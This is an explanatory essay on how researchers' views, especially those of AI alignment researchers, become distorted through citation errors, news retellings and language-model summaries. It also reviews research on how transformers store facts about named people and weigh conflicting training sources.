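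In 2025 Townsend said that he and Ashby had not been promoting the inverse efficiency score as a tested tool. He had been unaware of its popularity for a while, and was disappointed that readers had neglected the deeper arguments in the chapter. But he was open to the score proving useful, and didn't feel responsible for validating or suppressing it. A writer who corrected the record with "Townsend rejects the inverse efficiency score" would therefore be replacing one false account of his opinion with another. Even Townsend isn't a perfect source, since he once credited the formula to the 1978 chapter in a later paper.

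Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, describe another case in which readers took a description for advice. A review examined how many focus groups researchers use and found a median of 5 and a range from 1 to 96. Its authors later checked 205 articles that cited it and found that 50.7% treated the description as a norm, though the review had made no recommendation. People who write about AI could easily make the same mistake. If a researcher predicts that companies will race to build more powerful systems, someone else's article might describe that researcher as a supporter of racing.

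A correction from the person concerned may not help much. The design theorist Donald Norman published an erratum about his use of "affordance", a term he had taken from the psychologist James Gibson and used in a different sense. Later authors kept repeating the misreading, according to *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

### Thirteen million citations

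Individual cases are hand-picked, so Chen and colleagues used software to measure how closely citing sentences match the claims they cite (citation fidelity) across about 13 million sentence pairs. They started with the full text of some 42 million papers and kept only sentences that appeared to report a finding from a single source. In each cited paper, a second program picked out the sentences that stated results or conclusions, about 30% of the text. A model trained on human judgements then scored how well the citing sentence matched each of these, from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims).

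Authors usually cite a whole paper, so the software can't identify which sentence they meant. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the highest score that any sentence in the cited paper achieved, which they call an upper bound on fidelity. If an author misreports a paper's main finding but the claim resembles a remark elsewhere in the paper, the citation still scores well. The method could also occasionally score a citation too low, because the program might have discarded the sentence the author meant.

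Most citations scored around 3.5. Scores were higher when authors cited their own work, recent work, papers in their own field or papers that are free to read. They were also higher for medium-sized teams, and lower when the first author was more senior. The self-citation result is a useful check, since people ought to know what they wrote. The other patterns fit the idea that authors report a paper better when they have read it, though the study had no direct evidence of who had read what.

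Chen and colleagues tested for a "telephone effect", named after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and year of publication, in which both papers cited the same claim from the same original. One paper in each pair cited only the original, while the other also cited an intermediary, a paper that itself cited the original. Fidelity to the original was 0.06 lower in the papers that also cited an intermediary. It was lower still when the intermediary was itself unfaithful to the original, as one would expect if authors had picked up the intermediary's version.

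This effect is small, 1.5% of the scale's range, and could have another explanation. Authors who cite an intermediary may be using the original for a slightly different purpose, which would lower the match even if they had read the original carefully. On the other hand, some authors who cited only the original had presumably also read an intermediary, which would make the measured difference too small.

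The score doesn't measure falsehood either, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating a low score as a miscitation. A fair but broad paraphrase loses points. A pair can also score high despite an important change in meaning. In one of their examples of high fidelity, the original study had found that playing music and talking to a baby before birth was *associated* with fewer autistic-like behaviours, but the citing paper said it "might prevent" traits of autism. The pair scored 4.147, although an association is much weaker evidence than the citing sentence implies. Average similarity would be a poor test of whether a researcher's position had been reported accurately, because one "if" can reverse its practical meaning.

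### Kinds of error

Liu and colleagues sorted citation errors into nine categories. Four are fairly mechanical: a changed number, a reversed meaning, a swapped name or detail, and a "tortured phrase" such as "human-made consciousness" for artificial intelligence. Another four depend on understanding the source. An author may overgeneralize a specific finding, narrow a general one too much, cite a source that supports only part of the claim, or cite one that doesn't support it at all. The ninth category covers all other errors.

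They assembled 1,453 citations, of which 504 were correct, and asked eight language models to categorise each one. All eight were good at telling correct citations from incorrect ones, scoring above 89 out of 100 on a measure that gives both groups equal weight, but the best model scored only 60 on the full set of categories. Citations with no support in the source were the easiest to recognise. Claims that were too broad, too narrow or only partly supported, which are errors similar to the dropped condition, were among the hardest. Models also tended to read a tortured phrase or a wrong name as the correct one, and so missed the error.

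People created most of these errors deliberately by altering correct citations, so the proportions in the collection don't show which mistakes are common in real papers. But Liu and colleagues found a published example of every type except the catch-all. In one, a study of moth pheromones appeared as a reference for organic materials in electronics. A fault in the system that links references to papers had caused thousands of unrelated articles to cite the study by accident, so the error didn't come from anyone misreading it.

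### Language models as retellers

Language models now do much of the summarising that people used to do, and they distort claims in some of the same ways. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for changes such as turning "patients in the trial improved" into "the drug improves symptoms", or turning a result into advice. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, even when prompted for accuracy. The odds of a summary containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for summaries written by models as for those written by people.

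Newer models did worse than older ones in that study, but developers have since replaced all of them, and the trend may not have continued. The study's texts were scientific articles, whereas essays by alignment researchers are full of hedges like "I think" and "roughly". A model summarizing an essay may keep these hedges more easily than it keeps the size of a clinical sample, or it may cut them first to save space.

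Two studies tested what happens when models retell a text repeatedly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had models process text many times, mainly by translating it into other languages and back. Distortions accumulated, though tighter instructions reduced them. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez and colleagues (2024) had models rewrite one another's texts in long chains and tracked properties such as positivity, difficulty and length. These properties drifted towards certain typical values, and the effect was stronger when the instructions were open-ended than when the models only had to rephrase.

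Such a drift would matter more than random noise because it would push different chains of retelling toward similar results. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) found that an early ChatGPT model favoured negative and threat-related content when it summarised stories. If current models do the same, a researcher's warning would survive repeated summary better than the accompanying reasons for hope. That is a guess, since none of these experiments used a real person's opinions about AI.

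### Back into the training data

A model's distortion can reach later models if someone publishes it, a developer collects the page as training data, and the page passes the filters that remove poor text. There is good evidence for the first step. Fang and colleagues cite an analysis that found AI-invented references in about 300 of 17,000 papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They also cite an estimate by *Nature* and the company Grounded AI that tens of thousands of papers may contain at least one such reference. Authors and reviewers had missed them all, even though a quick search would have shown that the cited work didn't exist. A distorted account of a real essay is harder to spot, because someone has to read the essay.

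Reviewers seldom check citations. The 12 whom Fang and colleagues interviewed did so selectively and gave it low priority. Baethge and Jergas expect that AI could help detect quotation errors, but that it may also repeat those already in the literature. They suggest that their estimate of how common these errors are could be among the last largely unaffected by AI.

The effect of such text on later models is less certain. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained successive models on the output of earlier ones and found that rare material disappeared first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models avoid this collapse if the generated text is added to the original human text instead of replacing it. The web is more like the second experiment, since old pages mostly stay up. But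 both studies measured the general quality of what models produce, and neither traced a false claim about a person from one model to the web and into the next. No published study appears to have done so.

### Journals, newspapers and forums

Accounts of alignment researchers' views probably go wrong in much the same ways as citations do. Writers on any subject work from summaries, drop qualifications to save space and repeat what others have already repeated, as TechRadar did with Business Insider's report about Christiano.

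We can't use the 17% error rate for medicine to estimate the rate for news about AI, which could be 5% or 50%. An author in a medical journal cites a written source, and specialists read the article before it appears. A reporter may work from a recording and on a deadline, and an editor may write the headline. These differences might produce more errors than in medicine, but reporters also quote people directly far more than scientists do, and an exact quotation leaves less room for accidental changes of wording.

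The findings about who cites faithfully suggest that alignment researchers who write about each other on forums should give more faithful accounts than general reporters do, because they work in the same field, often respond to something posted the same week, and can read it for free. Accounts of a recent post should also be more faithful than accounts of a famous old essay that people think they already know. Podcasts may be an exception, because a three-hour interview takes a long time to check, even though it is free to hear.

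On a forum, a person who has been misrepresented can also reply within hours, which Porter and Jick could not do when authors misused their letter. But the reply may reach few of the people who saw the mistake, and a newspaper article based on the thread may leave it out.

Accounts of people's opinions can also go out of date, unlike most citations. An account of the 1980 letter that was accurate in 1981 is still accurate because the letter hasn't changed, but an accurate article about Halvard went out of date when she changed her mind.

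## How does a model come to know facts about a named person?

If a language model can report Ines Halvard's views without looking anything up, it is because training on pages about her changed its weights. Those same weights also produce its grammar and its French, and they contain no separate entry for her that someone could open and check. The best evidence on how this works concerns simple facts, such as which sport an athlete plays or an invented person's birthday. No published study appears to have traced how a model stores a researcher's opinion, so applying these results to opinions takes some inference.

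### From sentence to weights

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a training page contains "Ines Halvard favours a joint pause". When the model reaches "joint", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the model gave "pause" 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. At 50% it would be about 0.7, and at 100% it would be zero. The software calculates how the penalty depends on each weight and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, which makes "pause" a little more probable after similar words.

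One nudge to the weights seldom does much, but if many pages connect Halvard with a joint pause, the nudges add up. Training doesn't check whether a page is right about her, so a page that wrongly says she wants America to pause alone changes the weights in the same way. The penalty also depends only on the words on the page, so an article that leaves out her condition about China doesn't teach the model that condition.

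### How a model recalls a fact

A model consists of a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). Each token in the prompt has its own list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, processes each token separately. Information only moves forward through the text, so the last token of a name is the first place where the model can have the whole name.

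Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that the last token of a name matters a great deal when GPT-2 recalls a fact. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle". They then scrambled the numbers representing "Space Needle", so that the model usually got the answer wrong. Finally, they repeated the scrambled run, restored the original numbers at one token in one layer, and measured how much this raised the probability of "Seattle". Over 1,000 facts, scrambling the name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the name's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from feed-forward layers, so Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle ones store facts about whatever the prompt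 names.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then worked out a fuller sequence by switching off parts of GPT-2 and a larger model, GPT-J:

1. **The name gathers associations.** In the upper layers, almost half of the 50 words most strongly represented at the end of a name also appeared in Wikipedia passages about its bearer. For the quarterback Joe Montana they included "football", "NFL" and "retired". Switching off early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
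2. **The question reaches the end of the prompt.** The last token takes in the words that specify what to look for, such as "plays the sport of". Blocking this step lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.
3. **Attention picks out the answer.** The last token then draws on the enriched name. Blocking it from doing so lowered the probability by up to 60%. Before this step the right answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, among the words represented at the name, so a lot of selection happens here.

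If models retrieve a researcher's opinions the way they retrieve an athlete's sport, the name "Halvard" would first activate a mixture of things that training text associates with her, perhaps her employer, her co-authors and the word "pause". The rest of the prompt would determine which of them the model outputs.

Geva and colleagues examined only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their account explains how a model recalls a true fact, not how it makes something up. But none of the steps they describe depends on the fact being true. A model would presumably recall a false claim it had learned in the same way.

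### What later work has changed

Researchers now think that storage is messier than this. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that could turn a name into the right answer in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let a few layers process Merkel's name and gave the other layers numbers taken from the same prompt with Bill Gates's name in it. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the other layers to retrieve the fact.

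A typical fact needed about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, often with gaps between them, so no single layer held it. In about 80% of cases, a second, longer set of layers could also produce the same answer. Hochman and colleagues call the idea that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". They don't know whether the models use the second set in normal operation, since the experiment had to force them to use it. If the models do, a false belief about a person might survive an attempt to remove it from one place.

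Where facts are stored also varies between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but in Qwen models facts are more concentrated in attention. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) summarise the current view, which is that several mechanisms act at the name, at the words for the relation and at the end of the prompt, and their contributions add up. The 2023 account still holds in broad outline, in that the model gathers associations at the name and selects among them in later steps.

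A person's position, unlike their mother tongue, can also change over time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied questions whose answer depends on the year, using four open models. Mentioning a year helped in two ways: it shifted the model's representation of the name towards that year, and it separately favoured answers that fitted the year at the end of the prompt. A model might therefore learn both of Halvard's positions and give the right one to a user who asks about 2023, but only if its training text had connected each position with its year. An article that says "Halvard favours a joint pause" may not mention the year.

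These experiments mostly tested for answers of one word or token, a format that fits "pause" but not "a pause, provided that China signs up, and I'm about 60% sure". A model would probably recall the label more easily than its qualifications, but this is a guess.

### Memorising a page without being able to answer from it

A model can learn a page about someone almost perfectly and still fail to answer simple questions about that person. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of everyone, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. Because the people were invented, the models could only have learned the test answers from the biographies.

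Models trained on one biography per person could predict the start of each fact in the training text with over 99% accuracy, but they answered fewer than 10% of the test questions correctly. Using a larger model and showing it each biography 1,350 times did not solve the problem, but training on more varied text did.

| Training text about each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
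| One biography, with facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to identify facts from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could hardly ever identify the employer right after the name, but almost always could just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had learned which employer follows a particular birth date, city, university and degree, and a question that gives only the name contains none of those cues. The main exception was the birth date, which always came straight after the name. The model answered 33% of the questions about it correctly.

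When the order and wording varied between biographies, the name was the only cue that always predicted the facts. The model then associated all six facts with the name, and the classifiers could identify them as soon as the name was complete.

Commercial models are unlikely to fail as badly as the model in the first row of the table, for two reasons. First, the web contains plenty of questions and answers. When pretraining included the questions and answers about half of the people, instead of these coming afterwards, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% even with a single biography each. Second, well-documented people helped the model learn about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Ordinary text from books and Wikipedia didn't have this effect, so the celebrities'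 biographies had to resemble the others. Pages about Paul Christiano might therefore help a model learn from the only page about someone less famous.

Still, this suggests that models may not learn researchers' views from the researchers' own writing. Christiano set out his estimates carefully in one post. Several news outlets then reported a 50% chance of doom, each in its own words and with the details in a different order. Similar variation is what enabled models to answer questions about invented biographies. Given Christiano's name, a model may therefore recall the retold version more easily than the original, even if it has memorised both. It would associate his name with whatever the retellings have in common. If ten articles keep the number but omit what it was the probability of, the model would associate only the number with his name.

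No one seems to have tested this with a real person's essay and the articles about it. People also quote and repost well-known essays, which would expose a model to the original wording more often, but not to more varied wording.

### General patterns first, individuals later

Models learn what people in general are like before they learn about particular people. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a small model as it trained on invented biographies and found that it learned in three stages.

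At first the model learned how common each answer was overall. If a tenth of the people came from one city, it would give that city a probability of about 10% for everybody. A model can't do better than this without information about individuals. Its performance then stopped improving for a while, and this plateau lasted longer when there were more people. The model began to learn which facts belonged to whom only after the plateau.

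The plateau seems to be the period in which the model learns to look back at the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making a new model use the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau. Making some people appear more often than others also shortened the plateau, because the model could learn the general method from the frequent ones, but it then learned about the rarest people more slowly.

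As soon as the model learned facts about individuals, it also started giving confident wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data. It was less confident about them than about people it had learned about, but still much too confident. Before this stage, it would in effect have spread its probability across all the cities, but now it picked one. This suggests that a model that has learned little about a researcher may firmly attribute a specific position to them when "I don't know" would be correct. Developers train commercial models to admit ignorance, but this experiment included no such training.

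### How much fits, and what takes up the room

In a later instalment of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured, in bits, how much a model can store. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question, and a birthday in their data, with 67,200 possible dates, takes about 16. Models could store about two bits per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wordings, and about one if each appeared 100 times. At two bits per weight, a model with seven billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain.

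If a large model hasn't learned Halvard's view, the view probably appeared too few times in its training data, or among too much other text. Insufficient capacity is an unlikely cause, because storing whether someone supports a pause takes only about one bit, plus whatever is needed to link it to the right name.

That other text can be surprisingly costly. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk, which consisted of biographies of so many other invented people that the model saw most of them less than once. Although useful facts still appeared 100 times each, the model stored only about a twentieth as much useful information as before. More repetition largely made up for this:

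| Appearances of each useful fact, with seven-eighths junk | Useful information stored, compared with 100 appearances and no junk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times less |
| 300 | 3 times less |
| 600 | 1.5 times less |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times less |

The loss depended heavily on the kind of junk. When the junk was the same 1,000 biographies repeated in different words, the model lost nothing. Adding a marker to the start of every useful text, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss at 100 appearances from twentyfold to twofold. The model learned to prioritize the marked text without being told what the marker meant.

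The experiment suggests that the volume of one-off facts on the web interferes most with what a model learns about a researcher who has a few dozen mentions, while repetition of a few famous people's views may do little harm. It doesn't show that false articles about Halvard would push out true ones, because the junk was about other people and none of it contradicted the useful text.

### Who gets mentioned, and where in the sentence

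Models recognise facts about people less reliably when the people are rarely mentioned, and the order of the names matters too. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, could measure this because the OLMo models' training data is public. They searched 11 terabytes of it for the names of people and places in a public database, counting every known version of each name. About two-thirds of the names occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times.

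They then tested facts that mean the same when the two names are swapped, such as "A is married to B". They asked the model whether each statement was correct, and counted a fact as recognised if the model answered yes for any of up to 36 combinations of variants of the two names. The table shows the results for OLMo2-32B on marriages where one partner's name occurred over 100,000 times.

| Mentions of the less famous partner | Famous partner named first | Less famous partner named first |
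|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000–100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |
| Over 100,000 (both famous) | 66.6% | 67.3% |

In the last row, both partners are famous, so the columns just show the two directions of each fact, and the difference between them isn't statistically significant. Siblings showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, 78.6% against 67.5% in the rarest group. For places that border each other, the order made no significant difference in that group.

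He and colleagues suspect that the gap arises because famous people tend to be the subject of a sentence and so come first. People more often write that a film star married a dentist than that a dentist married a film star. A model that learns to name the dentist when given the star doesn't automatically learn the reverse. But every statement in this comparison was true, so a model that was more likely to answer yes after a famous name could also produce a similar gap, even if it had learned nothing more about the marriage.

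The direction of a question about an alignment researcher could matter in the same way. Suppose most pages that mention Halvard are about a more famous critic of hers and describe the critic's disagreement with her about pauses. A model might then identify the disagreement when asked about the critic but miss it when asked about Halvard. Someone who tested only one direction would misjudge what the model has learned.

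Models are also better at identifying who said something when that person is famous. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of quotations and asked for the authors. The models had no documents to consult, and nearly all had extended reasoning switched off. Even strong models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were right only about a quarter of the time, though developers have since released much stronger models, which may well do better. Accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame, measured by Google search results. Models were still more accurate for white authors, especially white men, than for equally famous authors from other groups.

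### Filling the gaps from the group

There are many pages about a prominent researcher such as Christiano, most of them written by other people. A model will probably have learned something specific about his views, and the main danger is that it learned somebody else's version of them. A junior researcher may have only a few posts and a staff page. A model asked about this person may fall back on what members of the same group usually think, for example by saying that a safety researcher supports a pause because their organisation campaigns for one. This is an inference that no study appears to have tested for researchers' opinions, but several results make it plausible.

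The closest experimental support comes from the invented biographies. In one version, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled three pairs of facts but kept the order within each pair, so the employer always came before the city of work. The model became much better at predicting the city once it had seen the employer, which suggests that it had partly learned the city as a fact about the company instead of the person. A model could similarly learn "people at this organisation want a pause" and apply it to everyone who works there. The shortcut was always right in the experiment because every employee worked at the company's headquarters, but colleagues don't always share an opinion.

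One example from Geva and colleagues also looks like a group effect. The words GPT-2 associated most strongly with Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". GPT-2 seems to have mixed in associations from elsewhere in the region. This is a single example from a weak model, and the method of reading words from its internal numbers is approximate.

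*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) also provides some second-hand evidence about real authors, from earlier research on matching texts to their writers. That research found no measurable demographic bias when the true author was among the options. When the true author was missing, the person chosen tended to be from the same demographic group as the true author. This fits the idea that models rely on group membership when they lack knowledge about the individual, though guessing who wrote a text is a different task from guessing what a person believes.

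The results from Zucchet and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their model learned the general pattern before it learned about individuals, as gap filling would require. But their invented people had random attributes, so there were no groups to generalise from. The model also wasn't simply falling back on the overall pattern when it made confident errors about unfamiliar people, since that would have made it less confident. A model asked about an obscure researcher might therefore produce the group's typical view, or the view of a better-known person with a similar name or job.

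Guessing a person's views from their group would often give the right answer, which makes the habit hard to notice. It would fail for people who disagree with their colleagues, whose opinions are often the most worth asking about. Even a person's employer doesn't reliably predict their views, since Leike and Hubinger both work at Anthropic but differ in how worried they are.

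## When sources disagree about a person, which version does the model learn?

A model can learn both versions. Suppose some pages about Ines Halvard report that she wants America to pause AI development alone, while others report that she wants a joint pause with China. Training doesn't force the model to settle on one version, so its weights can come to support both, with different strengths. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this an *intra-memory conflict* and predicts it for facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. A researcher's position often changes over time and is also disputed.

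Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for such conflicts inside four fairly small models in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They invented 2,000 people and gave half of them two biographies that disagreed about the person's university or employer. They trained one copy of each model on these texts and another on a version without the contradictions. In GPT-2 XL, both copies became steadily more certain of an answer through the middle layers. They diverged only at about layer 40 of 48, where the copy trained on contradictory biographies became less certain as rival answers gained probability. Pham and colleagues suggest that models may store the competing facts separately. But their attempts to switch a model's answer by transplanting internal activity worked much less well for real people and events than for invented people, so conflicts about someone like Paul Christiano may be messier.

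If a model has learned both versions, the one a user gets will depend largely on how strongly it learned each. That could depend on how often a version appears in the training data, how consistent it is, how credible its sources look, and how plausible it already was to the model. The evidence on these factors comes from mathematics problems, invented biographies and false facts about subjects such as baking and golf. None of it concerns alignment researchers.

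### The most frequent version

Training favors claims that appear often. Suppose 100 training pages contain the words "Halvard wants", of which 60 continue with "America to pause" and 40 with "a joint pause". If the model gives the first continuation a probability of p and the second 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). That average is lowest, at about 0.67, when p is 0.6. Raising p to 0.9 would reduce the penalty on the 60 pages but increase it so much on the other 40 that the average would rise to 0.98. When the context doesn't indicate which continuation follows, the model therefore does best by matching the proportions in its training text.

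Models may also learn which words appear together without learning what the sentences claim. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of LLMs* (Kang and Choi, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical model that names Hillary as Barack Obama's wife because "Hillary" appears near his name more often than "Michelle" does. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu) reports that models fine-tuned on a small amount of text tend to learn the co-occurrence of words instead of the fact. If the same is true of claims about researchers, an article headed "Halvard denies wanting America to pause" might strengthen a model's association between Halvard and wanting a pause.

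Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured the effect of frequency directly, though in mathematics and with a tiny model. He trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions and wrong ones that all followed the same false rule. The model gave the wrong solution the higher score in 72% of test pairs when 60% of the training solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong. These figures count the pairs in which the wrong solution scored higher, so they can exceed its share of the training text.

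### A slogan against careful wording

Frequency can favour a false version even when most pages are accurate. Suppose 60 pages repeat the slogan "Halvard wants America to pause AI", and 40 accurate pages are split evenly over four formulations:

- "a joint pause with China"
- "a pause if both countries sign up"
- "a pause, but not by America alone"
- "an agreement between Washington and Beijing to stop"

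A frequency-matching model gives the slogan a probability of 0.60 and each accurate formulation 0.10. The table also shows the effect of adding more accurate pages.

| Pages with the slogan | Accurate pages | Probability of the slogan | Probability of each accurate form | Probability of all accurate forms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
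| 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With 50 pages on each side, the slogan is still four times as likely as any single accurate form. A chatbot that always gave its most probable answer would repeat the slogan every time, although half of its sources were right. If it picked answers at random in proportion to their probability, it would be right half the time. Accurate pages would have to outnumber the slogan by more than four to one before any one accurate form became more likely than the slogan.

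This example exaggerates the slogan's advantage by treating the four formulations as unrelated strings. A model writes one token at a time, so formulations that begin with the same words share their probability until the wording differs. The slogan's advantage also depends on how the question is phrased. If someone asks "Does Halvard want America to pause alone?", all four accurate forms imply "no", and with 50 pages on each side, neither answer has an advantage. Varied wording can even help the accurate version, as it did with Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies.

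It seems reasonable to infer that this example extends to real researchers, because people copy short slogans, while accurate writers have to put a view's conditions in their own words. But nobody appears to have counted the pages that carry each version of a researcher's view and compared the counts with a model's answers.

### The most consistent version

The slogan example has one version of the error and several of the truth. When the errors vary and the correct answer doesn't, the same arithmetic can make a model look more truthful than it is. If a correct answer appears 50 times and 50 different errors appear once each, the correct answer is more common than any one error, so even a model with no preference for correct answers will favor it. Krestnikov designed his main experiment to remove this effect.

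He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the training text once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus the errors were scattered, which means that each wrong solution contained a random slip. In the other version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. After training models from scratch on each version, he calculated

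share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

where P is the probability that the model gives to a complete solution. The sum covers every wrong solution that his program could have generated for the problem, an average of 12 in the corpus with scattered errors. Right and wrong solutions were equally common, so a model that only matched frequencies would score 0.5 however many forms the errors took.

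| Model size, in parameters (weights) | Share for correct solutions, scattered errors | Share for correct solutions, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model favoured correct solutions by a modest margin when the errors were scattered, but not when they followed one rule. With rule-based errors, it favoured the correct solution 48.8% of the time. This is slightly below half mainly because the false solutions were shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the figure was 49.3%.

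The shares in the first column are low because small models spread a lot of probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training, and the sum counts all of it. The low shares don't mean that small models preferred errors. The 86-million model ranked the correct solution above the one error in its training text 87.4% of the time, so a simpler test comparing only those two solutions would have made the results look much better.

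Scattered errors had less influence than their frequency would predict, even when they were in the majority. With four different errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one a 20% probability, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. In a separate test, Krestnikov had the models write their own solutions. The model trained with scattered errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and the one trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. Some of that gap could arise because a correct answer needs less probability to rank first when the rest is split among several errors.

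Larger models behaved similarly. From 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share for correct solutions was about 55–57% against scattered errors and 49–51% against errors that followed one rule. It fell to 43–45% when the errors differed from problem to problem but a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. This suggests that predictable errors gain share even when they aren't identical. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the correct solution still beat the particular error in the training text, and the models might just have been worse at arithmetic.

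Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In half of the training text he replaced names consistently, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models preferred the true version in only 46–49% of cases, so they didn't filter out a consistent falsehood here either. He also tried replacing names at random, but a paragraph can then be wrong in too many ways to calculate that percentage, and he drew no conclusion from the random replacements.

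He reports one exception, an experiment in which a single false rule always added the same amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The preference for correct solutions was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% in the smallest model, and he has no tested explanation for this. This could matter here because many distortions of researchers' views also change one element of an otherwise accurate account. We can't assume that a model will always be neutral between a true account and a consistent false one.

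Most of the study concerns mathematics, and even its largest models are far smaller than commercial ones. Krestnikov has also withdrawn some of his original claims, including that models resist a false rule more strongly when it is more complicated. Using a better measure, he found that this apparent effect came from splitting.

Correct mathematics also has an advantage that accurate reports of opinions may lack. Every correct expansion of a(b + c) follows the same rule, so each example helps a model predict the others. Halvard's opinions follow no comparable rule, and a model can't work out her p(doom) from her support for a joint pause. Only their agreement with one another could make accurate accounts of her predictable. If that is right, a model will tend to learn whichever account is more consistent across sources, and the accurate one has an advantage only when she has stated her view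 clearly and people repeat it faithfully.

Some of the distortions described earlier were more uniform than others. Citations of the 1980 letter on addiction mostly dropped the same condition, and Krestnikov's models failed to filter out this kind of consistent error. The 2023 headlines about Christiano varied more, although several gave the same figure.

### The most credible source

A careful reader who wanted to know Halvard's view would trust her essay over a newspaper's summary of it. Training could similarly lead a model to rely more on some sources if those sources regularly helped it predict other text and the rest didn't. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra.

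In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source names. Definitions from the reliable source always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, while those from the unreliable source never did. For example, if the reliable source identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. In the second stage, the model saw new definitions from both sources, with no questions or answers to check them against. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had come from the reliable source, which shows that it had learned to absorb more from that source.

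The effect was small but statistically significant. It was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, and it grew with model size. On one test, the model did even better with definitions from a source it had never encountered, and this result is unexplained. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets, so we don't know how strong the effect is in ordinary pretraining.

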